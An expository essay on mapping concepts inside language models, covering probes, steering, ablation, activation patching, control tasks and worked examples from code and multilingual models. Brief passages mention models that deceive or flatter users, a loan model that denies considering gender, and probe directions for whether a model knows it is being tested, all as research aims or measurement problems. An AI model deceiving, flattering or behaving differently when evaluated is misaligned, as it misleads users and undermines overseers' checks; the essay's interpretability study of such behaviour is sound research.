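# Building an atlas of the concepts inside language models

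## The idea of a concept atlas and the parts of a model it describes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text should follow. Between input and output it computes long lists of numbers, one for each layer of the network at each position in the text. Each list is called an *activation*, and some patterns in activations appear to stand for concepts such as chess, deception or desperation. A concept atlas would be a catalogue of these patterns, with one *atlas entry* per concept. Each entry would record where the concept is in the model, what activates it, what it causes, and the evidence for each claim.

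The proposal starts from the question of whether the internal states that drive a model's behaviour are the same as the words it reads and writes. If they were, an atlas would add little to a dictionary. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, and his research group suspect that they are different, and built a graduate course called "Neural Mechanics" to investigate the question.

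### The Neural Mechanics proposal

*Week 0*, the opening text of Northeastern University's course, distinguishes concepts from words. Words vary across languages, change meaning with context, and often fail to capture the abstractions that reasoning depends on. *Week 0* treats a concept as whatever stays the same when the wording changes. Bau's group compares concepts to physical laws, which hold in any coordinate system, and expects them to be patterns spread over many units of the network. The group aims to find these invariants, characterise them, manipulate them, and finally map them.

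For an atlas, a *concept representation* is a pattern in the activations that stands for the same concept across different wordings and that the model uses. The second condition is needed because a pattern could stay the same when a text is translated from English into Chinese and still have no effect on what the model writes.

Bau explained the difference to the podcast host Yascha Mounk with the example of a model that rejects a woman's loan application. She asks whether it considered her gender, and the model answers that it did not. Her gender may well be recoverable from the activations, but she needs to know whether it affected the decision. The model's answer is poor evidence because developers train models not to show such a bias in their text. Bau would change the model's internal representation of her gender, leave the rest of the application the same, and see whether the decision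 changes.

The course ran in spring 2026. According to Northeastern University (2026), each team had a doctoral student from another field, computer scientists and a mentor from Bau's lab, and aimed to write a publishable paper on how models encode a concept from outside computer science. Suggested topics included burden of proof, politeness strategies and harmonic relationships in music.

The answers to two of the questions that Bau's group put to the students would determine what an atlas looks like. The first question is what belongs in it. The candidates are single neurons, directions in activation space, circuits (sets of components that carry out a computation together) and functional roles, and the best choice may depend on who will use the atlas. The second is how researchers can know they have found a concept, since a chance correlation or a quirk of the method could look the same.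 The group also asks which concepts deserve scarce research time, and whether a model could ever describe its own concepts if concepts are not words. It offers no settled answer to any of these questions.

In Northeastern University's *Prologue*, Bau gives three reasons for looking inside models: to catch models that deceive or flatter, to extract knowledge that models have and people lack, and to study an intelligence that evolution did not shape. He also names colleagues who doubt this work. For high-stakes decisions, Cynthia Rudin would use small models that people can fully understand instead of black boxes. Julius Adebayo has shown that many supposed explanations only highlight superficial patterns in the input. Adebayo's objection matters more for an atlas, because a large catalogue of plausible but wrong entries could easily be worse than no catalogue.

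### Forerunners in vision models

The course takes its template from work on networks that generate images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to produce images that resemble its training images. In *Local Relighting of Real Scenes*, Cui, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) used one that produced bedrooms. They chose a generated bedroom in which a lamp lit part of a wall, and marked the lit area by hand. Then they set each of the network's 5,120 control channels to zero in turn, regenerated the room each time, and ranked the channels by how much the marked area changed. The top channel controlled lamplight in this bedroom and in others. The training images had no lighting labels or before-and-after pairs.

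The lamp channel was an imperfect switch. Other high-ranking channels altered related things, such as the size of the lampshade or the colour of the light. When the researchers set the lamp channel to negative values, the network often painted an unnatural dark patch over the lamp.

In an earlier catalogue, *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the units of several image classifiers with 1,197 visual concepts. For each unit, they compared the image regions where it was most active with the regions labelled with a concept, and divided the shared area by the combined area. A unit counted as a detector for that concept if it scored above 0.04, a lenient threshold. To test whether single units were the right things to label, they randomly rotated the axes of one layer, which preserves all the information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80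 percent, so in that network, at least, the units lined up with concepts far better than arbitrary directions did.

A unit's activity can match the trees in a generated image without the unit causing the network to draw them. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) therefore forced sets of units off and on in image generators and measured how much tree area this removed or added. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on a scene classifier. The four units out of 512 that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Removing the top twenty lowered it to 53.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, but barely changed accuracy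 over all 365 kinds of scene.

The word "atlas" also has a precedent. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) takes one activation from each of a million photographs, arranges them on a plane so that similar ones lie close together, and draws a picture of the average activation in each small region. It maps combinations of neurons because a network rarely uses one neuron alone. The map shows only activations that the sampled photographs produced. OpenAI's *Microscope* instead covered eight vision models one neuron at a time and gave every neuron its own link. If somebody claims that a certain neuron detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, anyone else can look up all three neurons within seconds.

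### From a sentence to a prediction

Language models have different parts from these image networks, and an atlas of a language model has to name locations by the model's own parts. Almost all of these language models are transformers. *Neural Mechanics Week 1* (Bau, 2026) follows the unfinished sentence "Miles Davis plays the" through a transformer, which should predict "trumpet" as the next word.

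The model first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 150,000. Here each word is one token. A look-up table then gives each token a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The four vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which updates all four. A run of the model produces a grid of vectors, with text positions along one side and layers along the other.

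Each layer adds to the vectors and leaves the earlier contents in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running list at each position the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what one layer has written stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

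x_mid = x_old + attention(x_old and the earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

*Attention* moves information between positions. It relies on the *dot product* of two vectors, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. For vectors of a given length, the dot product is largest when they point the same way. A layer contains many attention heads that work in parallel. At the position of "the", a head computes a query vector, along with a key vector and a value vector for "the" and every token before it. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by a constant, gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights, applies one more matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "the". The vector for "the" starts with no information about music,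 but it can contain information about Davis after a head puts a large weight on "Davis".

The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. Its units are the *neurons*. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with a fixed input vector and passes the result through a non-linear function, which yields a single activation value, n. It then scales a fixed output vector, w, by that value, and the MLP adds the sum to the stream:

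MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

*Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), a set of class notes from Bau's lab, describes the input vectors as pattern detectors. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have an input vector that matches "jazz musician, playing something" and an output vector that favours brass instruments. Real neurons are often messier, and many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

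After the last layer, the model uses the final activation at "the" to choose the next token. The *unembedding matrix* holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score, or *logit*, is the dot product of its vector with the final activation. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. As an invented example, suppose activations had only three entries and the final activation was (2, 1, 0). If the vectors for "trumpet", "piano" and "car" were (1.5, 1, 0), (1, 0.5, 1) and (−1, 0, 1), their logits would be 4, 2.5 and −2. If these were the only words in the vocabulary, "trumpet" would get a probability of about 82 percent and "piano" about 18 percent.

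Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Ignoring some rescaling, Ferrando and colleagues split each logit into the direct contributions of every attention head, every MLP and the original token vector. This split leaves out indirect effects. For example, a head in an early layer may matter mainly for what it passes to neurons in much later layers.

### Terms for reading and changing activations

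The individual entries of the residual stream have no special status, unlike MLP neurons, each of which the non-linear function acts on separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, together with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers who work on the stream therefore usually look for a *direction*, an orientation in activation space that they specify with a vector. The dot product of an activation with a unit vector in that direction measures how far the activation extends along it. A *concept vector* is a direction that a researcher takes to stand for one concept. This use of directions rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the assumption that concepts are directions, that a concept's strength is the length along its direction, and that concepts combine by addition.

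A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept from activations. In the simplest case, it takes the dot product of the activations with a learned direction and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Bau told Mounk that simplicity is important because a powerful probe might compute the answer from information that the model never combined. Even a good probe shows only that the activations contain the information.

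Other tools translate activations into words. Northeastern University's *Week 1* describes the logit lens as applying the unembedding matrix to a middle layer as if it were the last. A *Jacobian lens* (J-lens) lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average over many contexts. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is a pair of models. One describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description.

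One has to interfere with a model to learn what it uses. *Steering* means adding a concept vector to the model's activations to change its output. In the three-number example, adding (0, 0, 2) to the final activation raises the logit of "piano" from 2.5 to 4.5 and leaves "trumpet" at 4, which makes "piano" the likelier word. *Ablation* means removing a direction, a neuron or some other component to see what depended on it. One can ablate a neuron by setting its value to zero, as Cui and colleagues did with their channels, and a direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it.

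*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts from two inputs that differ in a controlled way. For example, one might run the model on "Miles Davis plays the" and save the activations, then run it on "Glenn Gould plays the" and overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the model then predicts "trumpet", that activation carries information that the prediction depends on. The result depends on the choice of inputs, the size of the patch and the measure of success. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) therefore follows earlier methodological work in treating a patching result as evidence of a causal contribution under one set-up, not as a full explanation of how the model arrives at its answer.

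All of these operations are easier if each concept has a place to itself, but there may not be enough places. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. At that ratio, the neurons that have written to the stream by halfway through a fifty-layer model outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. *Superposition* is the proposal that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their patterns overlap, though researchers dispute how much this explains. Researchers try to separate the overlapping patterns with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns a large dictionary of items and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Each item is called a *feature*.

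## What an atlas entry must state and prove

An atlas entry must state the concept's name, the unit that carries it (a neuron, a direction, a group of directions or a circuit), its location, its triggers, its effects, the evidence and the cases where the entry fails. The location must specify the model, the layer and the position in the text.

### How the choice of unit changes an entry

Most of the other fields depend on the unit. Piotr Wilam has searched several code models for programming constructs such as loops and imports. In *What, Where, and How* (2026), Wilam trained probes on one of these models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, that distinguished a real construct from a bare mention of its keyword with 97.6 to 99.7 percent accuracy at all 28 layers. When Wilam instead counted strongly active single units, the signal specific to Python constructs was clearest around layer 19. An atlas of directions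 would therefore list these constructs at every layer, while an atlas of single units would place them in a narrow range of layers, and both would be correct. Fintan Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a network may contain several carriers and several formats of representation at once. If so, an atlas should let the unit differ from entry to entry.

Directions are the usual choice. *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024) gives a general argument from cognitive science that vectors can support everything people do with concepts. Distances capture similarity, so "robin" can lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. Addition and subtraction capture some analogies. For example, "apple" plus "cars" minus "car" is close to "apples". Multiplication can store facts, such as George Washington's birthplace. If the vectors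 for Washington and Virginia are multiplied element by element, dividing the product by Washington's vector gives back Virginia's.

Piantadosi and colleagues add that a vector means nothing in isolation. A computer can store the fraction a/b as the pair (a, b) and add two fractions by the rule

(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

When a fraction is written as a pair of integers (a, b), only the rules for adding and multiplying pairs make a the numerator. Similarly, an atlas entry that gives a concept vector but not what later layers do with it leaves out the vector's meaning.

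The argument's weakness is that vectors, with suitable operations, can imitate any symbolic system. The thesis would therefore fit almost any model, and it does not imply that each concept has one direction. Piantadosi and colleagues also concede that many schemes for storing facts need random vectors, which lack the similarity structure found in language models.

An atlas entry for a mathematical concept such as "ring" or "field" may need one vector for what activates the concept and another for what it causes. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) examined 48 emotions and 136 mathematical concepts, comparing the vector obtained from texts about each concept with the vector that makes a model write the concept's name. For mathematical concepts, the two were nearly at right angles, and the vector from the texts was too weak to make the model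 write the name. Similarity between vectors is also the same in both directions, so it can't show that every field is a ring but not every ring is a field.

### Four tests for a candidate

A candidate entry, whatever its unit, must pass four tests. The activations must contain the information, the pattern must persist across changes of wording and language, later computation must use it, and the representation must be capable of being wrong, with the model making errors when it is.

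Philosophers of cognitive science have long required versions of all of these tests except the one for wording and language. Jacqueline Harding (2023) calls them Information, Use and Misrepresentation, and turns each into an experiment in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*.

Information is the easiest to pass. Let Z be a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and let h be the activations. The information they share is

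I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) measures the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations. A probe's expected loss cannot fall below H(Z | h), so a good probe guarantees a minimum of shared information. If singular and plural are equally common, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

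To test Use, a researcher reduces the information about Z, leaves everything else in place, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding gives the example "The man with the children ___ at us", where a model should assign "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Without the information that the subject is singular, it should assign the two forms about equal probability. If an ablation changed a model's output from "is" to "was", the output would be worse, but the test would show nothing about number because the ablation had disturbed tense.

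For Misrepresentation, suppose a model wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the result supports the suspicion. Nobody can try every probe or hold every other property fixed, so Harding treats the support from any experiment as a matter of degree.

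Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the Misrepresentation requirement because success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly will still serve a driver who stays on them, and a perfect map will mislead someone who holds it the wrong way round. Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to one task, when a map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city. Yetman's own conditions require information that the system can exploit and that helps cause reliable behaviour.

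The error test is still worth keeping in an atlas, because people will consult one largely to find out why a model went wrong. Given Yetman's argument, if correcting the representation leaves the answer wrong, the fault may lie in the later layers. The complaint about tasks is harder to answer, since every experiment uses a particular task, but an entry can at least name the tasks behind its evidence and limit its claims to what they cover.

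### A worked example: the "for" loop

Python programmers use the word "for" to repeat an action over a list of items. A code model that handles such loops well might represent iteration, or it might only react to the word. The word can easily appear without iteration, because programmers also use it in comments, where it doesn't repeat anything.

*CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) used this fact to study a small eight-layer transformer trained on Python. The units were the 2,048 entries of each MLP's output, not the neurons inside the MLP. Wilam paired 43 grammatical constructs with 63 built-in objects, such as "print" and "list", and generated 50 snippets for each of 1,276 pairs. The snippets varied in their variable names, the unrelated code around them, and whether the construct stood inside a function or a class. A unit counted towards the "for" loop only if it stayed active whichever built-in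 object the loop appeared with.

Wilam then wrote 50 decoys for each keyword. In these the word appeared in a string, a comment, a variable name, a dictionary key or a printed message, and the construct itself was absent. For the keyword "break", one decoy set a variable called "breakdown_count" to 5. If A is the set of units active for the real construct and B the set active for the decoys, then

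concept fraction = (units in A but not in B) / (units in A)

The concept fraction is the share of units that are absent from the decoy sets, and it would be zero for a pure word detector. *CSP-Atlas* gives no separate figure for "for", but it reports totals for a group of 18 keywords that includes "for", "while", "if" and "return". At layer 5, under the strictest thresholds, 32 of the group's 55 units were absent from the decoy sets (58.2 percent), compared with none of the 36 units for built-in objects. With the lowest activation threshold, the keyword group's concept fraction at the same layer was 9.0 percent.

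The model therefore seems to react to more than the word, but the evidence is weak. Fifty-five units across 18 constructs is only about three each. Loops also come with colons and indented lines, so a unit that responds to indentation could be mistaken for a loop unit. The strict setting put a unit in the decoy set only if it was active in at least 80 percent of the decoys, so a unit active in 70 percent would have been left out. Wilam ran no causal test in this study.

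Wilam added an ablation test in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, setting the construct-specific units of a single layer to zero. If the model uses these units, removing them should lower the probability of the correct next token more in real constructs than in decoys, and by a wider margin than removing random units does. For "while" loops, the difference in log-probability was 0.051 in the expected direction, against 0.042 in the wrong direction for random units. For "for" loops it was 0.015 against 0.001, which Wilam classed as marginal. The test failed for "break", where removing random units had twice the effect. Information about "for" loops was present at every layer, but the evidence that the model used these particular units was weak.

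In November, Wilam (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measuring all 147,456 MLP neurons of another model, OpenCoder-1.5B, at the word "for" itself. Each neuron's score was its average activation in loops minus its average for the same word in other uses, divided by that neuron's ordinary variation. The highest-scoring 5 percent were the loop's "carriers". With a second, independently drawn set of prompts, 87 percent of the carriers were the same, whereas two random sets of neurons of that size would overlap by 5 percent on average.

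Python also uses "for" in comprehensions, which build a list in a single line by running through another list. Loops and comprehensions shared only 25 to 27 percent of their carriers. The model's vocabulary has separate tokens for an indented "for" and a "for" at the start of a line, and their initial vectors are as unrelated as a random pair. Yet loops that began with these two tokens shared 49 percent of their carriers. Wilam concludes that the model's "for" is neither a token nor a role.

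A comprehension iterates just as a loop does, so a model with one set of neurons for iteration should use it for both. Mostly this one does not. The name "iteration" would claim too much, and an entry based on the November study would read roughly like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Python "for" loop |
| Location | OpenCoder-1.5B, all 24 layers, at the word "for" |
| Unit | A set of 7,373 MLP neurons, many of which also carry other constructs |
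| Activated by | Loops, more than "for" in strings, comments, names or comprehensions |
| Effect | No figure for this loop alone. Across 16 constructs, removing the carriers raised the model's prediction loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing random neurons |
| Failures | Prompt length affects 49 percent of the neurons, and the code surrounding loops and decoys did not fully match |
| Evidence | Two draws of 720 loops and 720 decoys each, with no test of whether the model errs when the pattern is wrong |

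An entry's evidence field must be detailed. Wilam argues that a reading of neurons counts as a measurement only if researchers state which population of prompts it covers, how much the result changes with a new sample of prompts, and what evidence shows that the numbers come from the model. When they compare stages of training, they must also state the smallest change they could detect. Probes alone would have hidden the difference between loops and comprehensions, because after training they separated almost everything almost perfectly. Even in a version of OpenCoder with random weights, probes on one layer's neurons separated constructs from decoys with a median accuracy of 80 percent. This is why researchers compare probes with control tasks.

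### Heads that copy meanings

Neurons may be the wrong place to look for what a "for" loop and a list comprehension have in common. Bau's group found a hint of this while studying how models copy text. When they disabled some of the attention heads that copy token by token in Llama-3-8b and asked the model to repeat a short "for" loop, it wrote a list comprehension instead. This is a single example from a different model, but the network evidently retained the loop's meaning without its exact wording.

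*Induction heads* copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They cannot easily translate, because a word and its translation rarely split into matching tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for heads that copy whole words. They gave models a string of random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing), and then repeated the random string. In a second run, they replaced the first half of the prompt so that the model had nothing to copy. They patched the output of one head at a time from the first run into the second, at the position just before the word would repeat, and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax", the word's second token. If a head raises that probability before "w" has appeared, it has probably carried the whole word. Heads had at most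 a third as much effect on the second token of a random sequence.

Ablation showed that the two kinds of head have different functions. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the concept-level heads made the model less accurate at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but left word-for-word copying intact. Disabling the token-level heads ruined the model's ability to copy nonsense, but it could still translate. The results were less clear for Pythia-6.9b, one of the four models.

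Feucht and colleagues then tested whether the copied meanings depend on language. They took the outputs of 80 concept-level heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt asking it to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". Patching another group of heads, whose outputs encode the task, changed the output language but kept the meaning. This is stronger evidence than any available for the "for" loop, because the same pattern works across languages, later layers use it, and patching in the wrong meaning leads the model to give the wrong translation.

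### How far meanings are shared between languages

*Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) also describes a recurring finding that middle layers partly separate what a text means from the language it is in. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) describe a common three-stage proposal in which a model maps its input into a shared concept space, works on it there, and maps the result into the output language. They also point out that the main patching experiments, including the one on concept-level heads, used word pairs that a language model had translated. Their own data come from human translations.

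Wilam compared two programming languages, Python and Rust, and found that the units specific to iteration overlapped by 34 percent in Qwen's code model and by 53 percent in DeepSeek's. This is an easier test than comparing Spanish with Chinese, because Python and Rust both write such loops with the word "for".

A representation that several languages share may also be biased toward one of them. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-70B while it continued a French sentence about a boat. In the middle layers, the nouns for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English before the model wrote them in French, while other parts of speech did not. Models with less varied training data relied on English more. An entry called "water" might therefore describe something closer to the English word than to a language-independent concept.

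How much languages share concepts also depends on training. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports almost no sharing between distant languages in GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English, and more in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models. *Double Trouble* (2026) ran a controlled experiment on 40 models, including bilingual models trained on English and one of eight other languages. It placed 1,000 English concepts along 50 contrasts in meaning. In all 32 comparisons, the concepts' positions differed more between bilingual and English-only models than among English-only models. A second language can thus shift an English concept relative to its neighbours even when the English text stays the same. An entry that claims invariance therefore has to name both the languages tested and the model's training mixture.

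## Finding a named concept from labelled examples

The most direct way to fill in an atlas entry is to start with a named concept. A researcher collects texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, then looks for a direction along which the model's activations differ between the two sets. In MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the MIT mathematician Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan compares this to fishing with bait for one species, and searching without labels to casting a big net and sorting through the catch. Searching with labels finds only concepts that somebody has thought to name.

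### From texts to activations

The two sets of texts should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. One option is to write the difference into the prompts. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) asked models for their thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". To find the concept of fear of marriage, they began half of the prompts with an instruction to play someone afraid of marriage.

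The other option is to use existing text. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) wanted to separate the physicist Isaac Newton from the American football player Cam Newton. They took sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles and put the question "Is the following fact about Isaac Newton?" before every sentence.

Next, the researcher runs the model on every text, without having it generate anything, and saves the activations. A text of 30 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 960 activations, and researchers usually keep one per layer. They often use the last token, because attention allows its activation to include information from all the earlier tokens, though some average over all the tokens instead. To choose a layer, they compute a direction at each one and compare how well the directions work on texts they held back. The final score should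 come from a third set of texts, because the best of 32 layers will score well partly by luck.

### Two formulas for a direction

The simplest formula is the *difference of means*. If n₁ texts contain the concept and n₀ do not, the concept vector is

v = (1/n₁) Σ h (texts with the concept) − (1/n₀) Σ h (texts without it)

where h is the activation from one text. The usual alternative is a *logistic-regression probe*, which estimates the probability that a text contains the concept:

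p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training chooses the vector w and the number b that minimise

loss = −Σ [y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h))]

where y is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others. The concept vector is w. As *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes, it stands at right angles to the boundary that the probe draws between the two classes, so it need not point from one class's average to the other's.

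Suppose activations had only two entries, and four texts gave these values:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| With the concept | (1, 5) |
| With the concept | (1, −1) |
| Without the concept | (−1, 1) |
| Without the concept | (−1, −5) |

The means are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the difference of means is v = (2, 4). It points mostly along the second axis.

For the probe, b is zero because the four points are symmetric about the origin. With w = (w₁, w₂), the loss becomes

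2 log(1 + e^−(w₁ + 5w₂)) + 2 log(1 + e^−(w₁ − w₂))

Increasing w₁ always lowers this loss, because the first entry alone separates the classes. As w₁ grows, the best value of w₂ approaches (ln 5)/6, or about 0.27, so the direction of w approaches (1, 0), which is 63 degrees from v. At w = (5, 0.27), the probe already gives both texts with the concept a probability above 99 percent and the other two a probability below 1 percent. Software usually penalises large weights, and a strong enough penalty turns w back towards the difference of means.

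The probe is the better detector here. Dot products with (1, 2), which has the same direction as v, give the four texts scores of 11, −1, 1 and −11, so a text without the concept scores 1 while a text with it scores −1. But v is better for changing an activation. Adding it to (−1, 1) and (−1, −5) gives (1, 5) and (1, −1), the activations of the two texts with the concept. Moving the same points two units along the probe's direction, (1, 0), gives (1, 1) and (1, −5), and (1, −5) is far from both of those activations.

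Beaglehole and colleagues make the same point with a drawing of two ellipses, and find it surprising that directions learned for detection can steer a model at all. A classifier can tell English from Chinese by the script alone, so its success is no reason to expect its direction to make a model translate. An atlas entry therefore has to state which formula produced its vector.

### Confounds in the examples

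A probe can be accurate without having found the concept, because the two sets of texts may differ in other ways.

Several research groups have contrasted prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that resemble ordinary use, looking for a direction that represents whether the model is being tested. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six wordings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and wrapped every pair around the same tasks. Two directions found with the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means that they point the same way. When the wording changed, the similarity was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

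The wording also affected the conclusions. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, 21 of the pairs suggested that larger models are more aware of being tested, and 15 suggested the opposite. Two earlier studies had reached different answers to this question, and Noël could reproduce either by choosing a suitable pair.

A separate problem was that the texts used to score testing were artificial multiple-choice questions, while those for ordinary use were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words, without a language model, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Noël also built directions after flipping the labels at random, which should remove the concept. These directions still reached between 70 and 116 percent of the scores published in one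 of the earlier studies.

Models may still represent being tested, since Noël objects only to how researchers measured it. The remedy is to use more wordings, because adding test items barely helped. Noël estimates that a fair comparison of models needs about nine wordings, even on favourable assumptions, but researchers currently use one.

### Control tasks

A probe can also learn the task by itself. Suppose a model's activations encoded which word it was reading but nothing about the word's grammar. A flexible probe could still label parts of speech quite well by memorising that "dog" is a noun and "quickly" is an adverb.

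To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained each probe a second time on meaningless labels. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this *control task* only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They then defined

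selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, labelled parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy and scored 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was about as accurate on the real task (97.3 percent) but scored 92.8 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its accuracy on the real task was therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn almost any labelling of the words. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

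Selectivity can also change the layer where an atlas places a concept. The linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Going by accuracy alone, an atlas would place parts of speech in the first layer, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that this layer merely makes it easier to identify the word.

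*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving a word like "love" a single label, even though it can be a noun or a verb. The paper argues that such tasks reward pure memorisation and don't resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5 percent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, which includes extra bits for a complicated probe.

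The idea remains in use, and it works best when the control matches the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would let it recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

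Even a selective probe without confounds leaves open whether the model uses the information.

### The Recursive Feature Machine

The difference of means and the linear probe both assume that a concept varies steadily along one direction. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin developed a more flexible method. *Science* published their study on 19 February 2026 (Patringenaru, 2026, *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*). *Aggregate and conquer*, the preprint from a year earlier, describes the algorithm and the monitoring results.

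A *Recursive Feature Machine* (RFM) starts with a predictor that judges a new activation by its similarity to the labelled ones. The similarity of two activations x and z is

K(x, z) = exp(−(1/L) √((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)))

The constant L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards the distance, and at first all directions count equally. The predictor f is a weighted sum of the similarities between the new activation and every training example, with the weights chosen so that f fits the training labels.

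The RFM then computes the gradient of f at each training example. The gradient, ∇f, is the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the prediction fastest. From the n gradients, the RFM builds a new matrix:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The method then refits f using this M, so that differences along influential directions count for more, and repeats the cycle. Beaglehole and colleagues generally ran eight rounds at each layer. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction that most influenced the predictions.

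Multiplying each gradient by itself prevents opposite gradients from cancelling. If a concept is present at both ends of a direction and absent in the middle, the gradients on the two sides point in opposite directions and average to about zero. The difference of means would also be close to zero, but M would still pick out the direction. Its next eigenvectors can provide more directions for the same concept.

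To detect a concept, the team measured how far an activation extended along the concept vectors at each layer, joined the numbers from all layers into one list, and trained a second predictor on it. With two vectors at each of 32 layers, the second predictor works from 64 numbers instead of the model's full activations. To steer the model, they added each layer's top vector to the activations at that layer.

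The *Science* study covered 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News gives examples from each class: fears (marriage, insects, buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful, detachedly amused), favourite places (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace). For "conspiracy theorist", the researchers would use 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that are not. Patringenaru reports that finding a concept's patterns and using them to steer the model took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor.

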